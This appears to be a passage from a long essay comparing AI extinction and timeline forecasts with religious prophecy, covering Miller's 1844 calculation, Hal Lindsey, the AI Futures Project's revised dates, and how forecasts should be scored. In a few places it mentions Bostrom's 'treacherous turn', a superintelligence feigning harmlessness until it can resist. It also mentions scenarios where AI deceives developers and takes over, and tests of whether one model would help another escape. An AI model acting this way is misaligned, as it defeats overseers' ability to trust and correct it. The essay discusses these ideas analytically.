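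The two sayings are compatible because "this generation" refers to a period, like Coxon's "end of the decade", and the day within it can still be unknown. The first saying is difficult because that generation died. The USCCB editors read Mark as placing these events within the first Christian generation, and note that Luke places Christ's return later.

By the time of the second letter of Peter, which many scholars date to the early second century, mockers were asking what had happened to Christ's promised return. They argued that nothing had changed since their ancestors died. The writer first replies that Noah's flood had already destroyed the world once. This is a reasonable argument for anyone who accepts the flood as history, because a long run of ordinary years can't rule out a rare catastrophe. He adds that a thousand years are like a day to God, which protects the prediction but leaves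 "soon" with almost no meaning for humans. His last explanation is that God is delaying out of kindness, to give more people time to repent.

### Whether Jesus expected an early end

In *The Quest of the Historical Jesus* (1906), Albert Schweitzer wrote that Jesus expected God to end the present world within months, before the disciples had returned from a preaching tour, and that Jesus was wrong. Later scholars such as Dale Allison and Bart Ehrman have dropped much of Schweitzer's story but kept the main point. One of their arguments is that it would be odd if Jesus had not believed judgement was close, since both John the Baptist, whom he followed, and the earliest churches preached that it was.

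Other scholars deny that Jesus expected an early end. C. H. Dodd argued in 1935 that Jesus taught that the kingdom of God had already arrived in his ministry, and that it was his followers who later turned this into a prediction. Marcus Borg and John Dominic Crossan likewise attribute the sayings about a near end to the early church. These scholars have to explain why Jesus did not share a belief held by both his teacher, John the Baptist, and his followers. He may not have shared it, but having to explain the difference makes their position harder to defend.

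N. T. Wright accepts that Jesus set a limit of one generation but thinks he was predicting the fall of Jerusalem, which happened in AD 70. Hebrew prophets had used darkened suns and falling stars to describe political disasters, as Isaiah did for Babylon, so Wright sees no reason to read Jesus as predicting the literal end of the universe. This reading fits Mark 13 fairly well, though if Mark wrote after Jerusalem fell, he had the benefit of hindsight. It doesn't solve the problem in Paul, who told the Thessalonians that the dead would rise.

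Oscar Cullmann, writing just after the Second World War, compared the life and death of Jesus to the decisive battle of a war. An army can win that battle and still have to fight for an unknown time before Victory Day. By placing the decisive moment in the past, Cullmann made the date of the end much less important. In *When the Son of Man Didn't Come* (2016), Christopher Hays and four colleagues return to Jonah and argue that the promise of an early return depended on how people responded. That would explain the delay, but a condition is less convincing when readers discover it only after the deadline.

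Scholars disagree about whether the most famous prediction of a near end was mistaken, invented later, fulfilled or postponed. Anyone who counts it as a failed prediction takes a side in this dispute, perhaps the best-supported one.

### An end that may come at any moment

From the 1830s, the Anglo-Irish preacher John Nelson Darby taught a prophecy of a near end that the passage of time could not disprove. He divided Christ's return into two stages. Christ would first take true believers up to heaven, an event now called the rapture, and would return visibly only after a period of terrible suffering on earth. Enter the Bible traces the word to the Latin translation of Paul's statement that the living will be "caught up", but interprets the statement as only emphasizing how sudden Christ's return would be.

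Darby placed the signs foretold in the Bible after the rapture, so nothing has to happen before the rapture can occur. The Scofield Reference Bible of 1909 made this teaching familiar to millions of American Protestants. Many of them were wary of setting dates after William Miller's prediction for the 1840s publicly failed, and Darby's teaching let them expect Christ every day without naming a date.

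A prophecy that the end could come at any time gives believers a reason to be ready all the time. In Mark 13, Jesus compares his followers to servants whose master may come home in the evening, at midnight, at cockcrow or in the morning. Because they don't know when he will come, they can't safely sleep at any hour, and a night when he stays away doesn't show that they were wrong to watch.

The claim that the end "may come today" is a very weak forecast, because it requires only that today's chance is above zero. If the chance were one in a million every day, believers would be right to say that the end could come tonight, yet the median wait would be about 1,900 years. Preachers who want to say that the end is soon therefore need a further argument, and they have usually pointed to signs. In the 1970s, Hal Lindsey read the news as evidence that the period of suffering was near, and reasoned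 that the rapture must be nearer still because it would come first.

The American theologian George Eldon Ladd argued in *The Blessed Hope* (1956) that the New Testament doesn't support the belief that Christ could return at any moment. In John's gospel, Jesus foretells that Peter will grow old and die for his faith, so anyone who believed this could not have expected the end while Peter was still young. Defenders can reply that such obstacles disappeared long ago, but then the teaching applies only to later times and can't be what the first Christians meant.

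In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), a study of Miller's and Lindsey's speeches and writings, Stephen O'Leary treats time, evil and authority as the three themes of apocalyptic argument. Speakers explain why a good God permits evil by promising that it will end soon, and they rely on scripture or a special gift of interpretation to say how soon. Worsening news can then make the argument more convincing, because people who believe that evil peaks just before the end will see such news as a sign that the end is near.

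O'Leary also distinguishes two ways of telling the story. In the tragic version, history is heading for a fixed catastrophe and little time is left. In the comic version, which need not be funny, people make mistakes, learn from them and carry on, and the end is distant or symbolic. Most of the AI warnings in this comparison fall between the two, since the speakers think catastrophe is likely on the present course but hope to change it.

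In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), the literary critic Frank Kermode considers why failed predictions of the end do so little damage to the beliefs behind them. He argues that people live in the middle of history and need to imagine its beginning and end to make sense of their own place in it. When a predicted date passes, they can recalculate and keep the pattern. In modern literature, he thinks, the end has largely changed from a future event into a permanent condition, a feeling of living through a crisis or transition that never finishes. He puns that the end is no longer imminent but immanent. If Kermode is right, a strong sense of living at the turning point is weak evidence of being there, which supports MacAskill's suspicion of people who think their own time is special.

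### How AI figures "see" what is coming

In *Prophetic memory* (2026), the media scholar Lagerkvist, the Old Testament specialist Scheuer and the philosopher Coeckelbergh compare the language of prominent AI figures with that of the Hebrew prophets. They collected posts on X, books, interviews and news articles, starting with people who were prominent in the international press in 2023 and following leads back through the previous decade and forward into 2024. They searched for texts that combined AI with the apocalypse, doomsday or the end times, and also chose texts that seemed to express the rhetoric they wanted to study. They read the texts closely, as biblical scholars read scripture, looking first for recurring themes and then for what the speakers gain by them.

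They find that AI figures talk about the near future as something they can see. Two of the Hebrew words for a prophet come from verbs of seeing, and the authors see a parallel when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tells an interviewer what "we'll see in the coming years". Altman was predicting that language models would challenge Google's search business. The authors admit that the phrase may sound commonplace, but they argue that the speaker matters because journalists and politicians treat such people as seers.

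The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that AI could extinguish consciousness and leave the universe in "utter darkness". Lagerkvist and her co-authors compare this with Jeremiah's vision of a ruined earth under heavens without light, and the images are similar. Harari says he isn't a prophet, but they point out that Amos also denied being one.

The study shows that these resemblances exist, and it doesn't claim to be exhaustive. It can't show how common they are, because its texts were selected partly for their apocalyptic language. It also doesn't compare AI figures with, say, economists, who constantly tell interviewers what we will see next year. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as prophetic, neither tells the reader much. The study's claim that the speakers follow the biblical pattern without knowing it is also hard to confirm from what they say.

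### Comparing AI warnings with prophecy

AI forecasters see signs of danger in benchmark scores and in incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, much as Joel saw a sign of the end in a plague of locusts. The wars, earthquakes and famines of Mark 13 are poor signs because they occur in every century, but forecasters' measurements can either support a forecast or count against it. METR could have found no acceleration at Anthropic, and Naam's figures on real tasks did count against a date of 2027. What forecasters measure is also more closely connected with the event they predict. Jesus tells his disciples that leaves on a fig tree show that summer is near, but the leaves don't cause the summer, whereas AI that speeds up AI research helps to bring about the next stage.

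Some arguments about AI resemble the reading of signs. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot mentions the "treacherous turn" (Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*), Nick Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence might pretend to be harmless until it was strong enough to stop. Someone who accepts this can take bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as a possible disguise, and then nothing a model does will reassure them. Bostrom may still be right, because a clever enough system would have a reason to pretend. But people who use his idea need evidence beyond the model's outward behaviour, for example from studying how it works inside.

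Both traditions also tell people that they may be the last generation. In a 2024 interview with *The Guardian* that Lagerkvist and colleagues quote, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50", and that it could be two years or ten. Like "this generation", his estimate places the end within the lifetime of most listeners. But the last generation in religious prophecy usually has something to look forward to, whereas extinction by AI would leave no one to see their beliefs vindicated. Paul expected the survivors to meet Christ, and the Qumran sect expected to see its enemies punished.

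Thelot nevertheless fits AI into a six-part religious pattern: a flawed world, a prophecy, tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a divine or last-minute rescue, and finally utopia. Thelot takes the prophecy from optimists, who promise freedom from mortal bodies, and the threat to survival from people who fear extinction. Many people hold both the hope and the fear. But extinction would make utopia impossible, unlike the catastrophe in the religious pattern, which clears the way for it.

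Believers in an any-moment return can't prevent it, so they prepare themselves. AI warnings differ here too, because they are meant to get people to prevent the event. In this they are closer to the warnings of Joel and Jonah. Russell P. Johnson, in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, observes that religious and AI predictions both tend to contain an "if", with at least some people spared if they are faithful, or if developers align AI with human values.

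The people of Nineveh could avert the destruction Jonah prophesied by changing how they lived. Nobody can escape a superintelligence by private repentance, so an AI warning also has to claim that particular laws or research would work, and people can dispute that claim with ordinary evidence and arguments. If governments halt AI development and no disaster follows, the halt may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Jonah's prophecy left the same uncertainty when Nineveh was spared.

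Religious prophecy and AI warnings differ most in where their knowledge comes from. Hebrew prophets claimed to speak for God, while AI figures, as Lagerkvist and colleagues acknowledge, rely on what they have learned by studying and building the technology. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, calls the inventor Ray Kurzweil a prophet but traces his predictions to Moore's law, which it describes as a doubling of computers' processing power every two years. From this Kurzweil concluded that humans and machines might merge by about 2045. Anyone can check whether computers have kept doubling in power, whereas nobody outside the Qumran sect could check what God had revealed to the Teacher of Righteousness. It is also possible to accept that the doubling has continued and still doubt that a merger will follow.

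The difference is sometimes smaller in practice, as when Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report. People who can't examine the reasons have to decide whom to trust, and a Nobel Prize or a job at a leading laboratory may persuade them much as a prophet's calling once did. The expertise is real, but knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting when those systems will become dangerous.

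Thelot infers from the resemblance that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of old anxieties. This doesn't follow. Thelot's own examples of threats that fit the six-part pattern include an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for the Earth, their warning would fit the pattern just as well. They would point to signs in the sky, say that time was short, ask governments to act, and know things that the public did not. The warning's resemblance to the Book of Revelation would not affect whether the asteroid hit.

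A forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy counts against it only if false warnings share that resemblance more often than true ones. Nearly any warning of a near disaster, including a correct one, includes signs, a short time and a call to act, so these features do little to distinguish false warnings from true ones. Old anxieties may well explain why some people find AI warnings gripping, but those people can still be right about the danger.

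Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates predicted for the end of the world. None of the predictions of total destruction came true, but no one would be alive to read the list if one had. A long list of failures can still discredit a method. If people repeatedly calculate the end from the numbers in the Book of Daniel and are wrong every time, there is good reason to ignore the next such calculation. That record is little evidence about people who use benchmark data, because they use a different method and have made their own errors.

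## Fixed dates, probability forecasts and being wrong

William Miller, a farmer from Low Hampton, New York, made the most famous calculation of the end of the world from the Book of Daniel, and it failed twice in 1844. Probability forecasts can also be wrong, but one year without a catastrophe is weaker evidence against them than a missed date is against a fixed prediction. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much weaker.

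### How Miller arrived at 1843

Until 1816 Miller was a deist, who believed in God but not in the Bible as revelation. Miller recalled in *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (1845) that after his conversion he told a sceptical friend he would reconcile all the Bible's apparent contradictions or go back to deism. He spent two years reading the Bible verse by verse. He noticed that many of its prophecies specify a period, such as the seventy years of exile in Babylon, and that these had been fulfilled on time. He concluded that the prophecies whose periods had not yet ended would also be fulfilled on time.

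Miller relied mainly on Daniel 8:14, which says that after 2,300 days the sanctuary will be cleansed. He took this to mean that fire would purge the earth when Christ returned. He counted each day as a year, citing passages in Numbers and Ezekiel where God does the same. To find the starting point, he used Daniel's prophecy of seventy weeks, or 490 days, which he thought had begun at the same time and ended with the crucifixion in AD 33. LeRoy Froom's history *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4* gives Miller's sums. Both periods began in 457 BC (490 − 33 = 457), so the longer one would end in 1843 (2,300 − 457 = 1843). Most English Bibles of the time printed 457 BC in the margin as the seventh year of the Persian king Artaxerxes, which seemed to confirm the starting date.

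Two other periods led to the same year. Miller counted "seven times" of foreign rule over the Jews (seven years of 360 days, or 2,520 days, with each day taken as a year) from 677 BC, and 1,335 years from AD 508, when he thought the popes had become supreme. The agreement between the three calculations is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three counted days as years and Miller had some freedom to choose the event each one started from.

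He had also made a mistake in subtraction. The calendar goes straight from 1 BC to AD 1, so only 2,299 years separate 457 BC from AD 1843, and the 2,300 years end in 1844. The same correction moves the end of the 2,520 years to 1844, but the 1,335 years still end in 1843 because they all fall after AD 1, so the three periods no longer end together. Froom points out that most earlier interpreters had made the same mistake.

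### From 1843 to 22 October 1844

Miller hedged more than his reputation suggests. His lectures had "about the year 1843" on the title page, and he told audiences that the periods would end then if he had made no mistakes. In *Sketches of the Christian Life and Public Labors of William Miller*, he recalls that some fellow preachers criticized him in 1842 for including an "if". Newspapers wrongly reported that he had named a day, 23 April.

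William Miller's followers wanted a more exact date. According to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*, he announced in January 1843 that the end would come during the Jewish year, which he reckoned ran from 21 March 1843 to 21 March 1844. When the year ended, he admitted his error. Some people left the movement, while others looked for the mistake in the calculation, according to the chapter *William Miller Defends His Prediction* (2023).

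Miller's followers found a real mistake in the calculation, and correcting it extended the 2,300 years into 1844. They also adopted a different Jewish calendar, which started the year in April. The preacher Samuel Snow then argued that Christ would come on the Day of Atonement, the tenth day of the seventh month, which fell on 22 October. To explain the wait, Miller's followers cited Habakkuk's verse about a vision that delays, which the sect at Qumran had used for the same purpose. Miller eventually accepted the new date.

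On 10 November, the movement's leaders admitted in an address that they had "twice been disappointed" about the time. *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4* reprints part of the address.

The prediction depended on five premises: that Daniel's numbers foretell the end, that a day means a year, that the count starts in 457 BC, that the sums are right, and that "cleansing the sanctuary" means Christ's visible return. When the date passed, at least one of these had to be false, but the failure alone couldn't show which. In March it was reasonable to blame the sums, because they were wrong, and correcting them gave a new date that anyone could check. After October, believers could no longer blame the sums. One small group then decided that Christ had cleansed a sanctuary in heaven on 22 October, a claim that no observation could contradict.

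People had good reason to abandon Miller's method after its corrected version also failed. The failure did not refute the belief that Christ will return one day, because that belief had never depended on his calculation.

### Hal Lindsey's forty years "or so"

Hal Lindsey gave a much more obvious deadline in *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), which sold more than 35 million copies, according to Christianity Today. Lindsey identified the fig tree in Jesus's saying with Israel, which became a state again on 14 May 1948, and concluded that the generation that saw this would be the one that would not pass away. In a passage quoted by American Vision, he writes that a biblical generation is "something like forty years", and that "if this is a correct deduction", everything "could take place" within forty years "or so" of 1948.

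Many readers took this to mean 1988, but almost every part of the sentence can be read in another way. The prediction has failed if a generation means forty years, but it could remain open into the 2050s if a generation means the lifetime of people born in 1948. When an interviewer asked Lindsey in 1977 what would happen if he was wrong, he answered, "I guess I'll become a bum," as American Vision reports. In 1988 he still maintained that this was the last generation, but said that the Bible clearly teaches against "date setting". Christianity Today printed this in a report on the writer Whisenant, who had predicted the rapture for that September and moved it to 3 October when it didn't happen. Both of Whisenant's predictions failed within weeks, while Lindsey could go on as before because his wording was looser.

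The Gospel Coalition (2025), an evangelical website, compares Lindsey's prophecy charts with curves showing AI's growing capabilities. Its writer grew up with the charts and thinks both create urgency by showing people how far along a timetable they are. He also points out that the AI warnings come from people who build the technology and describe specific engineering problems, while the "Beast computer" that evangelicals feared in the 1970s came from a novel.

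A capability curve can also flatten, which moves the predicted date later, whereas no news after 1948 could change Lindsey's starting point. But to get a date from the curve, a forecaster has to decide how high it must rise before AI can do a particular job, and can change that height much as an interpreter can lengthen a generation.

### What a missed forecast should cost

Suppose forecaster A says there is a 50% chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2027, and forecaster B says 5%. At the start, we give each forecaster a 50% chance of having the right probability.

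A gave a 50% chance that the milestone wouldn't arrive, and B gave 95%. If it doesn't arrive, trust in A falls to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.95), or about 34%. A gave a 50% chance that it would arrive, and B gave only 5%, so if it does arrive, trust in A rises to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%. Trust in A falls much less if the milestone doesn't arrive than trust in B falls if it does, because B had nearly ruled out its arrival, while A had given both outcomes even odds.

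The table gives the same calculation for other forecasts, always against a rival who says 5%.

| Probability the forecaster gave | Trust if it doesn't happen | Trust if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 70% | 24% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 95% |

A preacher who is certain of a date is proved completely wrong when it passes. Miller qualified his prediction with an "if", so its failure counts slightly less against him.

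Repeated claims that something is near can be tested, even when each one is only a probability. Suppose that every January forecaster A gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving in the coming year, and it still hasn't arrived after five years. If A's forecasts were calibrated (so that events given 50% happen half the time), five misses in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, since 0.5 to the power of 5 is 0.031. If forecaster B gave 5% every year, a reader who began by trusting A and B equally would lower their trust in A to 34% after the first miss, then to 22%, 13%, 7% and finally 4%.

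Repeated forecasts take longer to test when they look further ahead. Someone whose median forecast is always twenty years away would have to miss five in a row, over a century, before the chance of doing so by bad luck fell to 3%. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions were much like those that had already failed.

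If we treat those predictions as medians of twenty years, renewed continually from the mid-1950s until 2012, there was about a 14% chance that AI would not arrive in that time. That makes the record poor but not damning. It is more worrying that the predicted wait stayed roughly the same for decades, as if evidence had no effect on it. Many predictors also gave a flat date rather than a median, so those whose dates had passed belong in the bottom row of the table.

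### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows later that year. In one of its endings, AI wipes out humanity around 2030. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* describes 2027 as the year the authors considered most likely for automated coding, but co-author Kokotajlo has said that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published.

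These statements are compatible, because the most likely year can come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 13% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027 itself, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and less to each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. Readers who took the title to mean that the event would probably happen by 2027 were mistaken, though the authors chose a title that made this mistake easy.

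The group has since changed its dates several times. Most of its forecasts in 2026 were for an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The November forecast was for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which must also be able to replace the people who decide what to research.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
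|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

Comparing different milestones can exaggerate or understate the changes. The Independent reported that the December update moved superintelligence to 2034, seven years later than in the story, but put the delay at about three years. Both figures could be right if the group's own earlier forecast for superintelligence was around 2031. Comparing the November forecast only with Lifland's August date for the Automated Coder suggests that his timeline shortened by about two years. It shortened by more, because the November forecast was for SAR, which is a harder milestone.

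Miller changed his date only after it had passed, and always to a later one. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and earlier three times in 2026, before any of them had expired. Forecasts should move like this if the forecasters are responding to evidence, but they would also move if the forecasters were reacting to whatever had impressed them most recently. Checking whether they said in advance which evidence would change their dates helps to tell the two apart.

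In December Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story. Because the story gave dates for many intermediate events, this was in a loose sense a test set in advance. But the new forecasts also came from a new model, and the dates alone don't show how much of the delay was due to the model.

The causes of the April change are easier to separate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four main reasons for it. Three concern METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which the forecasting model already depended on. METR had revised its method, new AI models had continued the fast trend, and the forecasters now thought the length was doubling about every four months rather than every 5.5. Anyone who knew the forecasting model could have predicted that such data would bring the date forward.

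The fourth reason was a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. He lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic, had impressed him. Cutting the required task length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved by well over a year in total. He may have been right to change the requirement, but he did so after seeing the model, and adjustments of this kind can produce almost any date.

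In August the group mainly changed its methods, adding forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues said their timelines had shortened only slightly, and were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. Lifland's published forecast gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

METR's report then caused the largest change. The August model had given the speed-up implied by METR's figures less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. This was a clear miss, because the model had forecast progress that was too slow. If a rival model had given the speed-up a 20% chance, someone who had trusted the two models equally would now put at most 17% of their trust in the August model. But the size of the miss depends on METR's estimate, which was partly a judgement, and the group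 published most of its methods for converting that estimate into a date only after seeing it.

Readers can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities move too much. Suppose Lifland's August figures implied a 15% chance of SAR by the end of 2027. If he is calibrated, his probability should later climb to 50% in at most 30% of such cases. If it did so in 40% of them, the predicted event would happen in half of those, or 20% of all cases, so he should have started at 20%. One jump from 15% to above 50% is therefore unremarkable. If he went back to 15% next spring and up to 50% again by the autumn, the earlier figures would become hard to trust.

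Kokotajlo and colleagues have also graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025. They concluded that reality was moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and they use that figure to estimate when coding will be automated. In the story this happens about 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would take about 35 months, until early 2028. In August they repeated the comparison and got 70–90%, which gives a date between the middle of 2027 and the beginning of 2028. In November Lifland and colleagues reported that one quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research, was five months ahead of the story, though this doesn't mean that everything else in it is ahead of schedule.

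The authors graded their own predictions and had to decide how to combine very different ones into one percentage. Even so, a pace of 65% is much closer to the story than to almost no improvement in AI. The grades cover the early part of the story, about what AI systems can do, but little of the later part, in which the systems deceive their developers and take over.

### Whether extinction forecasts can be tested

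Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that warnings of AI extinction are not falsifiable. She told Brown that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND similarly says in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that the forecasts are better understood as prophecies, because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

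The objection is strong against the final number. Suppose Hubinger had put the chance of extinction within ten years at exactly 10%, and a rival had said 1%. If people are still alive in September 2036, a reader who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would lower Hubinger's chance of being right from 50% to about 48%. If everyone is dead, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. We would learn almost nothing about which of them was right by waiting ten years.

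The probabilities also vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites one group of forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, and another that gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. Part of the gap exists because the groups were forecasting different events by different dates. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". She still thinks the lower figures are probably more accurate, but if people are clueless, that is a reason to distrust the low figure too.

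Khlaaf's objection is much weaker against forecasts of AI capabilities. No single outcome can strictly refute a probability between 0 and 100%, but people can score many such forecasts together, as they do with weather forecasts. A forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 will lose credibility within about a year if SAR doesn't arrive. Researchers can also test some of the steps between capability and disaster, such as whether training makes models more deceptive, or whether one model would help another escape.

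*When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) says that a credible forecast should state its assumptions and the observations that would change it. This is a more useful demand than falsifiability. The AI Futures Project largely meets it for capabilities. Coxon's post on X, which only reported other people's beliefs, did not.

### "Assuming no slowdown"

The November forecast for SAR assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A critic can reply that the forecasters will never have to admit a mistake, because if 2027 passes without SAR, they can say that companies slowed down. When Brown asked Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, whether he doubted that superintelligence was coming, Larsen gave a similar condition, saying it would happen "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". He gave no date, so his statement would not be proven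 wrong even if years passed without either the steps or the superintelligence.

A forecast can legitimately include a condition if people can check whether it was met. If nobody slows down, the forecast can be tested like an unconditional one. If everyone stops in January, what happens that year can't test the forecast and shouldn't change how much people trust the forecaster. Cases in between are harder to judge because someone has to decide afterward whether a slowdown was "substantial".

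Lifland has limited this excuse by estimating in advance how much particular measures would delay AI. He expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to cause a delay of about two weeks, so if companies adopt it and SAR still hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, a delay that short can't explain why.

In August, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assumed AI companies would go as fast as technically feasible. That assumption would excuse a missed forecast not only if companies deliberately slowed down, but also if a shortage of money or electricity held them back.

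### The long record of failed doomsdays

Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. This is the usual reply to the argument that predictions of extinction by AI will fail because past dates for the end of the world did. Suppose, for example, that people had made 200 predictions of human extinction, each with a 1% chance of coming true. Humanity would have had about a 13% chance of surviving them all. If it did, the survivors would see 200 failures out of 200, just as they would if every prediction had been nonsense.

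The reply is correct that the perfect record of failure proves less than it seems to, but survival may still be evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is evidence against the idea that each prediction had a 1% chance of coming true. Survival was 13% likely if that idea was right and certain if the predictions were all nonsense, so it favours the view that they were nonsense by a factor of about 7.5.

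Philosophers still disagree about whether having survived biases our estimates of extinction risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors will tend to underestimate the risk, because their past can't include a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. Teruji Thomas has since argued that there is no such effect to correct for.

The dispute doesn't affect most of the failed predictions. Miller and Lindsey expected believers to see Christ return. If either had been right, many people would have witnessed it, so the lack of witnesses is fair evidence against their methods. The same is true of forecasts about AI capabilities, since people will be around to notice whether companies still need human researchers. The reply from survival applies only to predictions of total extinction, so forecasters who have been wrong about the steps leading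 up to extinction can't use it to excuse those errors.

### If 2027 is quiet

In the week of METR's report, Mowshowitz warned that if the world neither ended nor changed radically in 2027, some people would call forecasters discredited and use this to dismiss every concern about AI safety. He thinks forecasters should lose some credibility in that case, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance, while others were 99% sure Clinton would win.

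If we had trusted Silver and a 99% forecaster equally, a Clinton victory would have reduced trust in Silver from 50% to about 42%, the same loss as the table shows for someone who gives 30%. The comparison is fair to anyone who gives SAR about a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, and a little generous to Mowshowitz himself, whose figure is somewhat higher but below 50%. It is too generous to people who say that SAR will probably arrive. Trust in someone who gives 70% would fall to 24%, a loss about three times as large as Silver's.

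Even so, a quiet year would not justify dismissing the subject. Someone who trusted A and B equally at first, and then saw nothing happen in 2027, would give A's view a weight of 34% and B's 66%. If A still says 50% for 2028 and B still says 5%, the combined probability is about 20%.

Mowshowitz also argues, correctly, that most events happen later than the earliest median a forecaster ever gives, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. An event has an even chance of falling after any one median chosen in advance, but the earliest of many medians comes from a time when the forecaster expected the event soonest. Critics who search a long record for that date will make almost anyone look too hasty. They would learn more by choosing which forecasts to check before seeing the predicted dates, for example by taking the one in force each January.

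People would also have to agree on what counts as a quiet year, because SAR could arrive inside a company while daily life carried on as usual. A large cyberattack by AI agents would mean 2027 was not quiet, but it would not show that the company that built the agents no longer needed its researchers.

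## What belief in a near end does to those who hold it

People who believe a forecast for 2027 have to decide whether to finish a degree, change jobs or pay into a pension long before the year is over and anyone can check the forecast. Almost everything known about their choices comes from interviews and their own posts. These accounts show that some people have changed their lives because of short timelines, but not how many have, or how common anxiety and burnout are among the rest.

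### Pensions, careers and hunger strikes

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts nothing into a retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he says in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the same reporter that he expects machines to do everything by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people are still around. Hope about AI can also lead people not to save, as can a mix of hope and fear. Elon Musk predicted that AI would create such abundance in a decade or two that nobody would need to save, according to *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026).

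Soares told Wong that there was no time left to develop adequate technical safeguards, and that he now focused much more on raising awareness than on research. That shift is reasonable for someone who thinks long research projects would finish too late.

Others have left universities or jobs. Forbes reported in August 2025 that a student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing equity worth about $1.7 million by refusing to promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI later let him keep it. Coxon left Anthropic shortly before his equity would have vested.

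People rarely risk that much money for a belief they don't hold. The software engineer Goedecke makes the same point about AI researchers in general, writing that anyone who looks for a hidden motive will be confused by what they say and do. But a costly resignation is evidence only that the belief is sincere. The Millerite farmers who left their crops in the field in 1844 were also sincere, and the end they expected didn't come.

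Some protesters have risked their health. Guido Reichstadter stopped eating at the end of August 2025 and spent the following weeks outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. A few days after he began, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind say publicly that it would stop releasing new frontier models if the other companies stopped too. Neither company agreed.

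Members of the group Stop AI, who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, planned to argue necessity in court. In California this defence requires, among other things, an emergency and the lack of any adequate legal alternative. A jury would therefore have to consider both imminence (how near the danger was) and urgency (whether anything else could have been done about it).

Violence appears to be rare, but court papers and news reports have linked at least two cases to fear of AI. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat. The protest group Stop AI said one of its founders had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence. In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Texas man with throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. According to the complaint, he was carrying a document about the danger of AI to humanity. Neither case shows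 how much belief in a near end contributed compared with everything else in the person's life. PauseAI, a larger group, requires its members to be nonviolent and condemned the attack on Altman's house.

### Advice from the early church

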